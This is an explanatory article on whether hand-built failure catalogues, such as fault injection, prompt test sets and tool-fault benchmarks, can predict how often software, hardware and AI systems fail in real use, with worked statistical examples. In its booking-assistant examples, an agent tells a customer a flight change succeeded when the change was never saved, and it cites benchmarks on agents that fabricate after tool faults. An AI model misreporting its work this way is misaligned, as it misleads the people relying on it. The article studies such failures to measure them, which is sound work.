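# Can hand-designed failure catalogues predict how often AI systems fail in deployment?

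## What is a failure catalogue, and what could its score predict?

A failure catalogue is a set of faults, inputs or scenarios that people choose in advance, or generate by rules they wrote, to test a system. Engineers and researchers have built such catalogues for processors, operating systems, image classifiers, language models and self-driving cars. The test usually produces a single score, such as 82% of cases handled. Many readers of that score want to know how often the system will fail once the public uses it. That failure rate depends on how the public uses the system as well as on the system itself, so only data from real use can show whether the score predicts it.

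### Fault, error and failure

The terms fault, error and failure come from dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably trust a computer system to do its job. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues give the standard definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. Slightly simplified, a fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is wrong behaviour that a user or another system can observe.

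Suppose an airline's booking assistant is a language model that can call a reservation tool. A customer asks it to move her flight to Friday, but a bug in the tool prevents the change from being saved, and the tool still returns "status: success". The bug is the fault, and it lies dormant until somebody asks for a change. The error is the false entry in the assistant's conversation history, which records the flight as being on Friday. The failure occurs if the assistant passes this false information on to the customer. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of case by suppressing a reservation update and leaving the success message in place.

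The assistant might instead read the reservation back, find the old date and try again, and the customer would notice a short delay at most. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never have an effect outside the system, so the number of faults is a poor measure of how many failures occur.

The labels also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. The company that sells the reservation tool would call the false success message a failure, because its customer (the assistant) received wrong service, while the team that builds the assistant would call it an external fault. Both descriptions are right, but a test report has to use one, or readers won't know what its failure count includes.

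### What people put in catalogues

Many catalogues work by fault injection, in which the tester introduces a fault or an error and watches how the system responds. The method was first used on hardware, where an engineer disturbs a chip electrically or uses software to flip a single bit in memory while the machine runs. Arlat notes in *Dependable Computing and Assessment of Dependability* that the bit-flip is strictly an injected error, because it imitates the consequence of a physical fault rather than the fault itself. The result is usually the share of injected errors from which the machine recovers.

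Software engineers instead insert bugs on purpose. Some make mutants, which are copies of a program with one small artificial bug inserted by rule, and count how many a test suite detects. This count measures the quality of the tests, and only indirectly that of the program. Others start from real bugs. In *Field Studies on Resilience*, Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues examined published corrections to 12 open-source programs and sorted 668 bugs into types, such as a missing function call or a wrong value in an assignment. The types are precise enough for a tool to insert similar bugs elsewhere.

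Safety engineers often list possible failures without injecting any faults. They go through the design of a brake or a pump part by part and note each way they can think of for that part to fail, along with the causes and effects. The best-known procedure for this is failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers can then measure what share of the listed failures the design guards against or, years later, what share of the real failures were on the list.

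To test image classifiers, researchers take a standard set of test photographs and use formulas to add noise, blur or artificial fog at several strengths. Then they count how many photographs the classifier labels incorrectly.

For language models, the entries in a failure catalogue are prompts. People write some of them, and other models write more when instructed to attack the target model. Some come from real use, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are conversations chosen because the company's earlier models had difficulty with them.

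Catalogues of faulty tool replies are newer. They apply to agents, which are language models that act through tools, like the booking assistant. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) uses 9 types of fault across 8 tools and 30 tasks. The entries in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) range from an accurate timeout message to a reply that looks normal but contains an error, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%.

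All these collections vary in how representative they are, meaning how closely their faults or inputs resemble those met in the field, in kind and in frequency. A catalogue can easily match the field in kind but not in frequency. For example, a catalogue containing false success messages matches the field in kind if live tools do sometimes send them. To match it in frequency too, the catalogue would need roughly the same proportion of these messages as occurs among real tool faults, which few catalogue authors know.

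Duraes and colleagues collected real bugs because they hold that the usefulness of fault injection depends on how representative the injected faults are. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* applies a stricter standard by comparing injected bugs with residual ones, which survive testing and ship with the product. An injected bug that the developers' routine tests always catch does not represent the bugs users will encounter well, however natural it looks in the code. Arlat adds that injection methods that take less effort tend to be less representative.

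Some catalogues are deliberately unrepresentative, though, and that is not a defect. The survey *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* describes the purpose of software fault injection as anticipating worst-case scenarios, so a catalogue built for that purpose should not be filled with ordinary cases.

### The score and the rate

A catalogue score is the share of a catalogue's entries that a system or test suite handles, detects or fails. A score of 90% can be very good or very bad, depending on which of these it measures. A field failure rate is the number of failures per unit of real use, such as per hour for a server, per mile for a car, or per 100,000 turns for a chat assistant, where a turn is one reply.

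The score and the field rate have different denominators. The score is divided by the number of entries in the catalogue, which its author chooses. Suppose the booking assistant fails 40 of 100 test cases. If the author adds 50 easy cases and the assistant handles them all, the failed share drops from 40% to 27%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The field rate can also move without any change to the assistant, because the mix of customer requests changes. In a week of storms, for example, far more customers than usual ask to rebook.

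A formula that Arlat uses shows what an injection test leaves out. He sketches the dependability of a system as

$$1 - \Pr(\text{fault}) \times \Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{fault}) \times \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{error}),$$

where the vertical bar means "given". Whoever injects a fault sets the first probability to one. The experiment then measures the other two, and the result is conditional: it describes what happens once something has already gone wrong. Say a tester breaks the reservation tool in 100 conversations and the assistant passes on the false confirmation in 40 of them. If the live tool loses one change in 10,000, customers will receive about 4 false confirmations per 100,000 booking changes. If it loses one in 100, they will receive about 400. The test score is 40% in both cases. (Even this sum assumes that the live fault resembles the injected one and strikes in similar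 conversations.)

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* makes the condition explicit. The experimenters discarded every trial in which the planned fault never fired, keeping 1,694 of 1,920, which is the right choice for studying recovery. They also ran fault-free trials as a baseline. But they chose the mix of faulted and fault-free trials themselves, whereas in real use one hopes the tools work in the great majority of conversations.

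Prompt catalogues have the same gap between denominators. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports that GPT-5.5 avoided disallowed output in 82.2% of cases on Challenging Prompts about harassment, so it failed in 17.8%. OpenAI also had the model answer conversations broadly typical of recent traffic, and estimated from these that about 0.056% of turns might break the harassment policy. The failure rate on Challenging Prompts is about 318 times the estimated rate in typical conversations.

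Neither number is a mistake. OpenAI estimated the smaller one before release, for the model without the product's other safeguards, and expected the real rate to be lower. It also states in the card that error rates on these prompts, including the larger number, do not represent average production traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats this warning and extends it to tests of behaviour towards users under 18, whose results readers should not take as estimates of frequency in typical use.

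Failure rates measured in the field are also imperfect. Duraes and colleagues value field measurements because the workload is real, but they acknowledge that such studies often miss important configurations and that most of the available data exist because an incident prompted someone to record them. If an agent fails to move a customer's Thursday flight and she cancels the trip without noticing, the failure is never counted. Comparing a catalogue's score with a field rate also makes sense only if both use the same definition of failure. In one run described by He and colleagues, the agent tells the user that the flight has changed and only afterwards reads the unchanged reservation. A strict grader would count the first message as a failure, but an airline that counts complaints might not count it if the agent corrected itself in time.

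### Four claims that a score might support

People use catalogue scores to back at least four different claims:

- The catalogue finds failures worth fixing.
- It ranks systems correctly, so that the system with the better score also fails less in use.
- It predicts whether failures will rise or fall when a new version replaces the old one.
- It predicts the absolute rate, such as 56 failures per 100,000 turns.

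Finding failures is the least demanding use of a catalogue. An engineer needs to reproduce the failing case and agree that a user could run into it, but doesn't need to know how often that would happen. Ten test cases that expose the unsaved booking are useful even if their score predicts nothing. Avižienis and colleagues call this activity fault removal and distinguish it from fault forecasting, the attempt to estimate how many faults remain, how often they will cause failures and with what consequences. The same injection experiment can serve either purpose, which is probably one reason people move so easily from "this test found serious problems" to "this test measures how serious our problem is".

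A ranking and a forecast of direction both compare two scores, but a ranking compares systems that do the same job for the same users. A forecast of direction compares this month's system with next month's, and its use may change in between. If a new version of a flight-booking assistant can also book trains, customers will ask it for train journeys, and total failures may rise even though it handles every flight request better than the old version did.

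Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI make similar distinctions in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. After a model is released, they check whether their list missed any important kinds of misbehaviour (taxonomy coverage), whether each known kind rose or fell as forecast (directional accuracy), and how close the forecast rates were to the real ones (rate calibration). They consider calibration the most ambitious because a forecast with accurate rates also gets the direction right, while a forecast can get the direction right without accurate rates. Even an exact rate for a known problem won't reveal an unknown one.

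### Correlation and calibration

Correlation measures whether two quantities move together, while calibration measures whether a forecast value matches the value that later occurs. An example with three invented assistants shows how much the two can differ.

| Assistant | Catalogue entries failed | Failures per 100,000 real turns | Forecast per 100,000 turns, if one reads the score as a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
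| A | 10% | 100 | 10,000 |
| B | 20% | 200 | 20,000 |
| C | 40% | 400 | 40,000 |

The catalogue puts the assistants in the right order. The usual correlation coefficient between score and rate is exactly 1, the highest possible value, because the coefficient ignores any constant factor between the two columns. Yet every forecast is too high by a factor of 100. (Williams and colleagues express such misses as the larger of forecast over outcome and outcome over forecast, so that 100 times too high and 100 times too low count as equally bad.)

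Dividing the forecasts by 100 may sometimes be reasonable, but finding that factor requires field data on A, B and C, and the correction works for a new assistant D only if the same factor applies to it. Suppose D's developers trained it on prompts much like those in the catalogue. It fails only 5% of the entries, so the corrected forecast is 50 failures per 100,000 turns, but in use it produces 300. The forecast is six times too low, and the ranking is also wrong, since D has the best score and the second-highest failure rate in use. Williams and colleagues compare their own method with a conversion of this sort. For each category, they fit a straight line, on logarithmic scales, relating earlier models' results on Challenging Prompts to the same models' rates in production, then use the line to forecast the next model's rate.

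A forecast can also be calibrated without ranking the systems. If three systems fail 190, 200 and 210 times per 100,000 turns, a forecaster who predicts 200 for each is off by at most about 5% but can't tell which system is best.

### Why a release decision needs to know which claim holds

Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one that avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Judging frequency requires a failure rate. If a company's assistant produces 10 million turns a day and behaves like assistant A in the table, it will fail about 10,000 times a day. A manager who mistakes the catalogue score for a rate would expect a million failures a day and might hold back a product that is better than the one it would replace. If the catalogue contained mostly easy cases, the same mistake could let a bad product through. A trustworthy ranking is enough to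 choose between two candidates for the same job, but the company needs the rate, at least to within a tolerable factor, to decide whether any candidate is good enough or how many people it needs to handle complaints. Severity matters as well, and a team may rightly block a release over one grave failure, however rare. Companies do use catalogue scores when deciding whether to release a product. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), for example, Challenging Prompts feed into the company's launch decisions.

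## What would have to be true for a catalogue score to give a field failure rate?

A system's failure rate in use is an average over everything people do with it, weighted by how often they do it. A short equation shows when a catalogue score gives that rate.

### The exposure equation

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, starts from single inputs. The failure probability of a simple program is a sum over every input it could receive. Each input contributes the probability that a user submits it, multiplied by 1 if the program fails on it and by 0 if it doesn't. (A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so for such a model the 1 or 0 becomes a probability.)

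Nobody can list every input, so engineers group inputs into classes, such as date changes and refunds. Each use has to fall into exactly one class, or the sum will count some uses twice. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, multiply the share of requests in each class by the failure probability within that class and add up the products. Their classes cover all requests. A failure catalogue usually covers only some of them, so the equation needs one more term for the rest:

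$$\text{field rate} = p_1 f_1 + p_2 f_2 + \dots + p_k f_k + p_0 f_0$$

The exposure share $p_i$ is the fraction of real use that falls in class $i$, and $f_i$ is the probability that the system fails on a real use of that class. The last term covers uncatalogued uses, which have share $p_0$ and failure probability $f_0$. All the shares add up to 1. The result is the number of failures per use, which is easier to read when multiplied by 100,000.

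The equation is true by definition, in the way that a shop's sales are the sum of its departments' sales. Any error in a forecast must therefore come from the numbers that somebody puts into it, and a catalogue provides only some of them. It gives the share of its own test cases that the system fails in each class. To get from there to a field rate, three conditions must hold:

- Somebody knows the exposure shares.
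- The test cases in each class fail as often as real cases of that class.
- The uncatalogued uses add few failures, or somebody has measured how many they add.

### A worked example

Suppose an airline is choosing between two booking assistants, system A and system B, which are unrelated to the assistants in the earlier table. The airline's catalogue covers three classes of customer request. Assume for now that the test cases fail exactly as often as real requests do.

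| Class of request | Requests per 100,000 | A fails | B fails | A's failures | B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date changes | 5,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 100 | 25 |
| Refunds on part-used tickets | 500 | 10% | 20% | 50 | 100 |
| Passengers who need medical oxygen | 5 | 30% | 60% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Unweighted average, or total | 5,505 | 14% | 26.8% | 151.5 | 128 |

If the airline simply averages the three failure percentages, A looks almost twice as good as B. But A has 151.5 failures per 100,000 requests in these classes and B has 128. The unweighted average gives the oxygen requests the same influence as the date changes, which are a thousand times more common. (The airline may still care more about the oxygen requests because a failure there could be dangerous. That is a reason to report them separately, since a failure rate that mixes them with date changes would hide them.)

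The table covers only 5,505 of the 100,000 requests. A failure rate of 0.1% on the other 94,495 would add 94.5 failures, and a rate of 0.3% would add 283.5. If both systems have the same failure probability outside the catalogue, B stays ahead by 23.5 failures. But if A fails on 0.1% of these requests and B fails on 0.3%, A is clearly better, with 246 total failures to B's 411.5. B loses its lead once its failure probability on uncatalogued requests exceeds A's by about 0.025 percentage points, or one request in 4,000, and the catalogue cannot reveal such a difference.

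The exposure shares can also change the ranking. If customers ask for 1,000 refunds on part-used tickets instead of 500, A has 201.5 catalogued failures and B has 228. A has fewer than B only when these requests exceed about 735 per 100,000.

Some rankings don't require exposure shares. If one system fails less often than the other in every class, including the uncatalogued one, it will have the lower overall failure rate for any mix of customer requests, provided both systems get the same mix. This doesn't apply to A and B, because B is better than A at date changes but worse at the other two catalogued classes. A single average score doesn't show whether one system is better in every class, so catalogue authors should publish results by class.

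Counting bugs leads to the same mistake as averaging classes, because some bugs almost never cause a failure. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed bugs each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing 100 such bugs prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single bug that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

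In *Efficiency Analysis of Defect-Detection Techniques*, Wagner (2004) studied a three-year German project that built a military information system. He saw no correlation between the number of faults testers found per person-week and the reduction in failure rate that a statistical model attributed to each week of testing. But this was only one project, its records of effort were vague, and the failures came mostly from functional tests whose mix of cases may not have matched real use, so Adams's figures are the better reason to distrust bug counts.

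### Where the exposure shares come from

Software engineers call the full set of exposure shares an operational profile. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines the profile as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes a systematic way to determine it.

In practice, the profile lists operations, tasks such as "process a fax call", because there are too many individual inputs to list. Musa gives an example in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. Fone Follower, which he adapted from a real AT&T project, forwards a subscriber's calls to whatever number the subscriber has entered. The testers had 500 test cases to distribute among its operations and, following the profile, gave 85 of them (17%) to fax calls.

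Testers who draw their cases at random from an accurate profile don't need to weight the results, because each operation turns up in the tests about as often as it does in use. Musa and Ackerman say that if nobody changes the software, the failure rate at the end of such testing should match the rate in the field. They want suppliers to check this, which requires knowing how much customers use the product as well as how often it fails, so they suggest building in a usage meter that counts transactions or commands.

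Random tests still leave uncertainty because their number is limited. Zhao illustrates this with an invented customer-support service whose target is a serious failure rate below 2.5% in billing disputes. The measured rate is 1.8%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the company can't yet claim the service meets its target. If many of the tests share a customer or an incident, they contain less information than the same number of independent tests, so the correct bound is even higher.

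Musa thinks exposure shares are usually not hard to get. The previous release or a similar product may have usage records, and a company has often estimated demand for each function before it approves a new product. Without either, he says, people can usually make a reasonable guess. Zhao is less optimistic about language models, because the classes would have to combine the user's purpose, language, expertise and earlier conversation, among other things. Many of those combinations are rare in the records, and privacy rules limit what the company can look at.

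Pietrantuono and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that they disagree about how much an error in the shares affects the predicted failure rate. In 99.4% of the configurations that Musa examined, the error in the predicted failure rate was less than a fifth of the error in the shares. Chen and colleagues found that the prediction error grew linearly with the error in the shares. Pietrantuono and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in the models and the systems studied.

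In the exposure equation, assigning 10% of use to the wrong class changes the predicted rate by 10% of the difference between the two classes' failure probabilities. If the system fails equally often in both classes, the error doesn't change the predicted rate.

Results from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, show how large the effect can be. They tested several models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90% of the BoolQ questions and 84% of the RACE-H questions correctly. For GPT-4o the figures were 90.9% and 55.2%. Now suppose that the share of RACE-H questions rises from 10% to 90%, with BoolQ questions making up the rest. From these accuracies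 one can calculate that Sonnet's failure probability goes from 10.6% to 15.4%, while GPT-4o's goes from 12.7% to 41.2%. A rough profile would be good enough for Sonnet and nearly useless for GPT-4o. (These mixes are assumptions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues didn't measure what any real group of users asks.)

Shares also change after release. Pietrantuono and colleagues point out that a pattern of use that seemed unlikely before deployment may become the normal one, so they treat the shares as uncertain and update them as requests arrive. This makes the forecast more accurate just after deployment, but a company that has to decide before release doesn't have those observations yet.

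### Do test cases fail as often as real ones?

Even a perfect profile doesn't show how often each input within a class occurs. Pietrantuono and colleagues admit that nobody can estimate the frequency of every input, so engineers make convenient assumptions that may be wrong. One is that all inputs in a class are equally likely. Another, which Pietrantuono and colleagues adopt, is that the mix of inputs within each class stays the same when the class becomes more or less common.

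The Fone Follower testers followed a rule of the first kind. They assigned 85 cases to fax calls, then chose among the types of fax call with equal probability. Suppose there were only two types, local and long-distance, and the service failed on 0.1% of local calls and 2% of long-distance ones. Testing both types equally would give a failure rate of 1.05% for fax calls. If 95% of real fax calls were local, the real rate would be about 0.2%, so the test result would be more than five times too high, even though the testers had given fax calls as a whole the right share of the test cases.

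The problem is worse with language models because two prompts that mean the same thing can have very different failure rates. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The failure rate for a catalogue entry that uses one tidy format could therefore be far from the average for the requests it is supposed to represent. The experiment doesn't measure how large the error would be in practice, which depends on the formats people use.

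Splitting a class into smaller classes can make the cases in each more alike. But each new class needs its own exposure share and enough test cases to measure a failure probability, and the author has to guess in advance which differences matter. A more direct solution is to draw test cases at random from real requests of that class. Cases picked because a system had failed on them will make the class look harder than it is.

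### Correcting a deliberately skewed test set

Musa and Ackerman describe a simple correction for deliberately unrepresentative test sets. In one of their examples, testers encounter failures twice as fast as users would because they avoid repeating similar cases, so the engineers halve the measured failure rate. Like the factor of 100 in the earlier table, this factor of two may not hold for another system.

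Importance weighting makes the correction class by class. If class $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of real use and a share $q_i$ of the test set, each test case from that class gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The estimated failure rate over $n$ tests is then

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{c(j)}\, y_j,$$

where $c(j)$ is the class of test $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if the system failed that test and 0 if it passed. A class that is ten times as common in the tests as in real use gets a weight of one tenth.

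Suppose the airline runs 200 tests in each of its three classes, so that every $q_i$ is one third. Date changes make up 5% of real requests, so they get a weight of 0.15. The weights for part-used tickets and medical oxygen are 0.015 and 0.00015. System A fails 4, 20 and 60 tests in the three classes, in that order, which gives a weighted sum of 0.909. Dividing by 600 gives 0.001515, or 151.5 failures per 100,000 requests, as in the table. System B fails 1, 40 and 120, and the same calculation gives 128 per 100,000.

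This also shows how weak the evidence for B is. Its single failed date change accounts for 25 of those 128 failures. If B had failed two of the 200 date changes instead of one, which could easily happen by chance, its estimate would be 153 and it would no longer be ahead of A. The airline used a third of its tests on oxygen requests, but even a system that failed all 200 of them would add only 5 failures per 100,000 to its estimate. The total would be more accurate if most of the tests covered classes of request that are common and have uncertain failure rates.

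With importance weighting, testers can plan a single set of tests that both finds bugs and estimates the failure rate. They sample likely failures more often than they occur, record each case's selection probability, and weight the results accordingly to get an unbiased estimate. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) describes such a method by Guerriero and colleagues for image classifiers. The method samples from operational data, using extra information to pick images that the classifier will probably get wrong, and still produces an unbiased estimate. Most failure catalogues don't start from a random sample, so nobody knows how likely a given case was to be included. Their users can still weight the classes, but must assume that the cases within each class are typical.

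*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example where that assumption fails. Weighting the old test data by users' attributes corrects for a change in a service's mix of users, but it doesn't help if otherwise similar users have become more active, because the data still describe the old activity.

Importance weighting fails for a class with no test cases. The class's $q_i$ is zero, so computing the weight would require dividing by zero, and there is no test result to weight. Zhao says the same of any region that the tests exclude. In the airline's catalogue, 94.5% of requests fall in classes with no test cases.

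A common version of the formula makes this gap easy to miss because it divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tests. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) and *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, both use this version. It is sensible when the test set covers the whole target population. For system A it gives 2.75%, the correct failure rate among catalogued requests. Reading that figure as the rate for all requests assumes that uncatalogued requests fail as often as catalogued ones. It would mean 2,752 failures per 100,000, when the total in the example was between 246 and 435.

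A class with very few test cases causes a milder version of the problem. Each case may get a very large weight, so one unlucky failure can dominate the estimate. *CORA* limits the weights to a fixed range, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. It doesn't claim that its weighted version keeps the exact statistical guarantee of the original method.

### Estimating what the catalogue misses

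The obvious way to measure the uncatalogued remainder is to look at a random sample of it. If the airline examined 10,000 uncatalogued requests, it would expect about 10 failures at a rate of 0.1% and about 30 at 0.3%, which is enough to tell the two apart. Somebody has to judge all 10,000 outcomes, though, and needs access to real requests in the first place. (If the sample contains no failures, statisticians can still calculate an upper bound on the rate. Another technique, error seeding, uses deliberately planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remain, but a number of bugs isn't a failure rate.)

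A team that already has a log of real failures can also ask how many kinds of failure it has yet to see. Ecologists face a similar question when they try to estimate how many species their samples have missed, and *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for species. A standard tool for such problems is the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to a 1953 paper and has its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It uses only two numbers:

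$$\text{share of next failures that will be of a new type} \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of failures in the log, and $N_1$ is the number of types that appear in it exactly once. If $N = 200$ and $N_1 = 30$, about 30/200, or 15%, of the next failures should be of types not yet in the log.

This works because each failure in the log can be compared with the other 199 as if it had come after them. For 30 of the 200, no other failure is of the same type, so someone who had seen only the rest of the log would not have seen that type before. The share of such failures in the log is a reasonable guess at the share of future failures that will be of a new type.

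*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the least favourable distribution of types, the estimate's expected squared error is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, where n is the number of observations. In that case, the typical error with 200 failures is about 5.6 percentage points, so the 15% in the example could well be 10% or 20%.

That calculation assumes the failures are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. This is often untrue of real logs. Suppose 40 of the 200 failures came from one outage. If the team counts the outage as a single event, it has 161 failures, including 31 whose type appears only once, and the estimate rises to 19%. A new feature or a new group of customers can also cause types of failure that were impossible when the team collected the log, and no calculation on the old log will include them.

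The log also has to record different types of failure equally well. Customers will report a crash more readily than a plausible wrong answer, and if nobody reports one type of wrong answer, the estimate leaves it out. The team also needs a fixed rule for what counts as one type. An analyst who files every wrong date under one heading will find fewer types that appear only once than an analyst who separates wrong days from wrong months, and will therefore get a lower estimate from the same log.

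The 15% is a share of failures, so the team has to multiply it by the total failure rate to get a rate for new types. If system A fails 246 times per 100,000 requests, about 37 of those failures would be of types not yet in the log. The number the catalogue misses is different, because the log may contain types that nobody has added to the catalogue. The team can count those directly.

Repairs change the meaning of the estimate. If the team fixes every type of failure in the log and introduces no new bugs, all later failures will be of new types. The 15% is then an estimate of how much of the old failure rate is left, which is about 37 failures per 100,000 requests, down from 246.

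## Do injected hardware faults predict how often real hardware fails?

Hardware engineers have unusually good ways to check fault-injection results. They can put a chip in a neutron beam to produce real faults quickly, and some companies now run so many processors that very rare faults turn up every week or two. Forecasts based on injection come fairly close to beam measurements if someone has measured how often the underlying faults occur. The evidence is much weaker for chips that are defective or worn out.

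### The coverage factor

The coverage factor of a fault-tolerant system, written $c$, is the probability that the system recovers once a fault has produced an error. If such faults arrive at a rate $\lambda$, then

$$\text{rate of uncovered failures} \approx \lambda\,(1 - c).$$

A small increase in $c$, from 0.99 to 0.999, makes uncovered failures ten times rarer, because the share of faults that get through drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

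Arlat illustrates this with two identical computers that do the same work and a switch that passes on the results of one of them. When one computer fails, the system should detect the failure, use the other and have the first repaired. Suppose each computer fails once every 2,000 hours. The pair then has 1,000 faults per million hours, of which 10 bring the system down if $c$ is 0.99 and 1 does if $c$ is 0.999. The second computer may also fail while the first is under repair. If repairs take four hours, this adds about 2 system failures per million hours in both cases. Raising $c$ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore cuts the total only fourfold, from about 12 to 3, even though it cuts the first kind of failure tenfold.

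Injection estimates the coverage $c$ but not the fault rate $\lambda$. Arlat points out that fault tolerance tends to raise $\lambda$, because the extra components can break too. Two computers have twice as many faults as one, so the protection has to work well enough to make up for the extra faults.

$c$ also depends on which faults the engineer injects, because it is a weighted average, like the field rate in the exposure equation. Suppose a server recovers from 99.9% of memory faults but only 90% of faults in the processor's control logic. If 1% of all faults are in the control logic, $c$ is about 0.998. If 10% are, $c$ is about 0.989, and the server fails to recover from more than five times as many faults. An engineer who injects only memory faults would report 0.999 in both cases.

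The workload also matters, because an error in a piece of data does no harm if the program never uses it. *Towards a Fault-Injection Benchmarking Suite* (Wang, Thunig and Schirmeier, 2024) compares two builds of the same small checksum program, one using a minimal software library and the other running on the eCos operating system. Injection into the eCos version produced 97% more silent wrong results and 801% more timeouts. Even a description such as "tested on a checksum program" therefore doesn't specify the workload well enough to reproduce the result.

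### How better coverage can hide more failures

*Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) describes three common mistakes in interpreting injection results. The paper covers single bits that flip at random in a computer's memory. It defines coverage as the share of all possible flips that leave the program's behaviour correct. Each possible flip is one bit at one moment of the run.

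Testers can't try every possible flip because there are far too many, so they take a shortcut. If a program writes a value to memory and reads it back later, flipping a given bit at any moment in between has the same effect, so one injection can stand for the whole interval. The first mistake is to forget this when calculating coverage, the share of possible flips that don't cause a failure. In one small example, the shortcut reduces 108 possible flips to 8 tests. If 4 of the 8 cause failures, coverage appears to be 50%. But each of those 4 stands for 7 possible flips, so 28 of the 108 cause failures and the true coverage is 74%. The same error made the coverage of one real test program look like 54% when it was 87%.

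Testers make a related mistake when they sample at random from the shortened list instead of the full set of possible flips. A value that stays in memory for a millionth of a second then has the same chance of being selected as one that stays for an hour, even though a flip is much more likely to hit the second.

The most serious mistake is to compare two programs by their coverage, the share of possible bit flips that don't cause a failure. Schirmeier and colleagues show this with a tiny program that prints "Hi". Of its 128 possible flips, 48 cause a failure, so its coverage is 62.5%. They then add four instructions that do nothing, which makes the program run longer and raises the number of possible flips to 192. The same 48 cause a failure, so coverage rises to 75% even though the program is no safer.

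This also happened with a genuine protection scheme, which stores checksums and duplicate copies of important data. Schirmeier and colleagues had applied it to two test programs for an operating system:

| Program | Version | Coverage | Possible flips that cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIN_SEM2 | Original | 87.97% | 508 billion |
| BIN_SEM2 | Protected | 99.99% | 0.315 billion |
| SYNC2 | Original | 87.07% | 0.0855 billion |
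| SYNC2 | Protected | 98.76% | 0.502 billion |

Coverage improved for both programs. But while the scheme made BIN_SEM2 far safer, it made a run of SYNC2 almost six times as likely to fail. The protected SYNC2 takes 32 times as long to finish, which leaves much more time for a flip to occur. (Per hour of operation, it actually fails less often than the original, by a factor of about 5.5. It just completes far less work in that hour. Someone who needs a given number of runs should care about failures per run.)

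Schirmeier and colleagues recommend comparing the number of flips that cause failure, extrapolated to all possible flips if the testers tried only a sample. This is enough to rank two versions of a program, because memory bits flip at the same rate for both and the rate cancels out. Calculating an absolute failure probability requires that rate. Three large studies of memory chips found rates between 0.044 and 0.066 flips per megabit per billion hours. At the average rate, a run of the protected SYNC2 fails with a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-21}$, assuming that all memory bits are equally likely to flip and nothing else in the machine goes wrong.

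### Checking injection against a neutron beam

Failures this rare would take too long to observe naturally. Many natural bit flips come from neutrons that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, so engineers expose chips to a much stronger stream of them. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports tests of neural networks running on circuit boards at beam facilities in Britain and the United States. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per hour at sea level, so a day in the beam equals more than 2.6 million years of natural exposure.

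To calculate the natural failure rate, experimenters divide the number of errors by the number of neutrons that hit each square centimetre of the chip, then multiply by the number that would naturally hit that area per hour. A chip that made 100 errors during one day in this beam would naturally make about 4.3 per billion hours. The calculation works only if neutrons strike one at a time, as they do in nature. The experimenters kept the error rate below one per 1,000 program runs so that two errors would hardly ever coincide.

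*Demystifying Soft Error Assessment Strategies on ARM CPUs* (Chatzidimitriou et al., 2019) compared fault injection with neutron-beam testing on an ARM Cortex-A9 processor. The researchers ran 13 test programs on the real chip in a neutron beam and injected more than 80,000 faults into a simulation of the same processor. For most programs, the injection results were good predictors of how often the program would produce a wrong result or crash. However, they greatly underestimated how often the whole system would crash. The researchers attribute this to proprietary parts of the hardware, which the simulator couldn't model. For all failures together, the rates from the two methods differed by less than a factor of ten.

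Dos Santos and colleagues (2021) made the same comparison for graphics processors (GPUs) in *Demystifying GPU Reliability*. In most cases, their forecast of silent wrong results was within a factor of five of the beam measurement. Crashes and hangs were again harder to predict, because most of them came from faults outside the arithmetic units, which injection tools that corrupt instruction results can't reach.

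An error of a factor of five or ten is tolerable for some decisions, such as whether a memory needs error correction. It is too large for choosing between two designs whose failure rates differ by a factor of two, unless the error is about the same for both. In both studies, the forecast also leaves out failures that start outside the parts of the chip that the simulator models.

Results also depend on the level at which faults are injected. Cho and colleagues (2013) injected faults at a high level, into memory and registers, and compared the results with injections into the processor's individual storage circuits. The results differed by up to a factor of 45. Schirmeier and colleagues accept that high-level injection may be inaccurate, but they suspect that part of this gap arose because Cho and colleagues compared coverage percentages.

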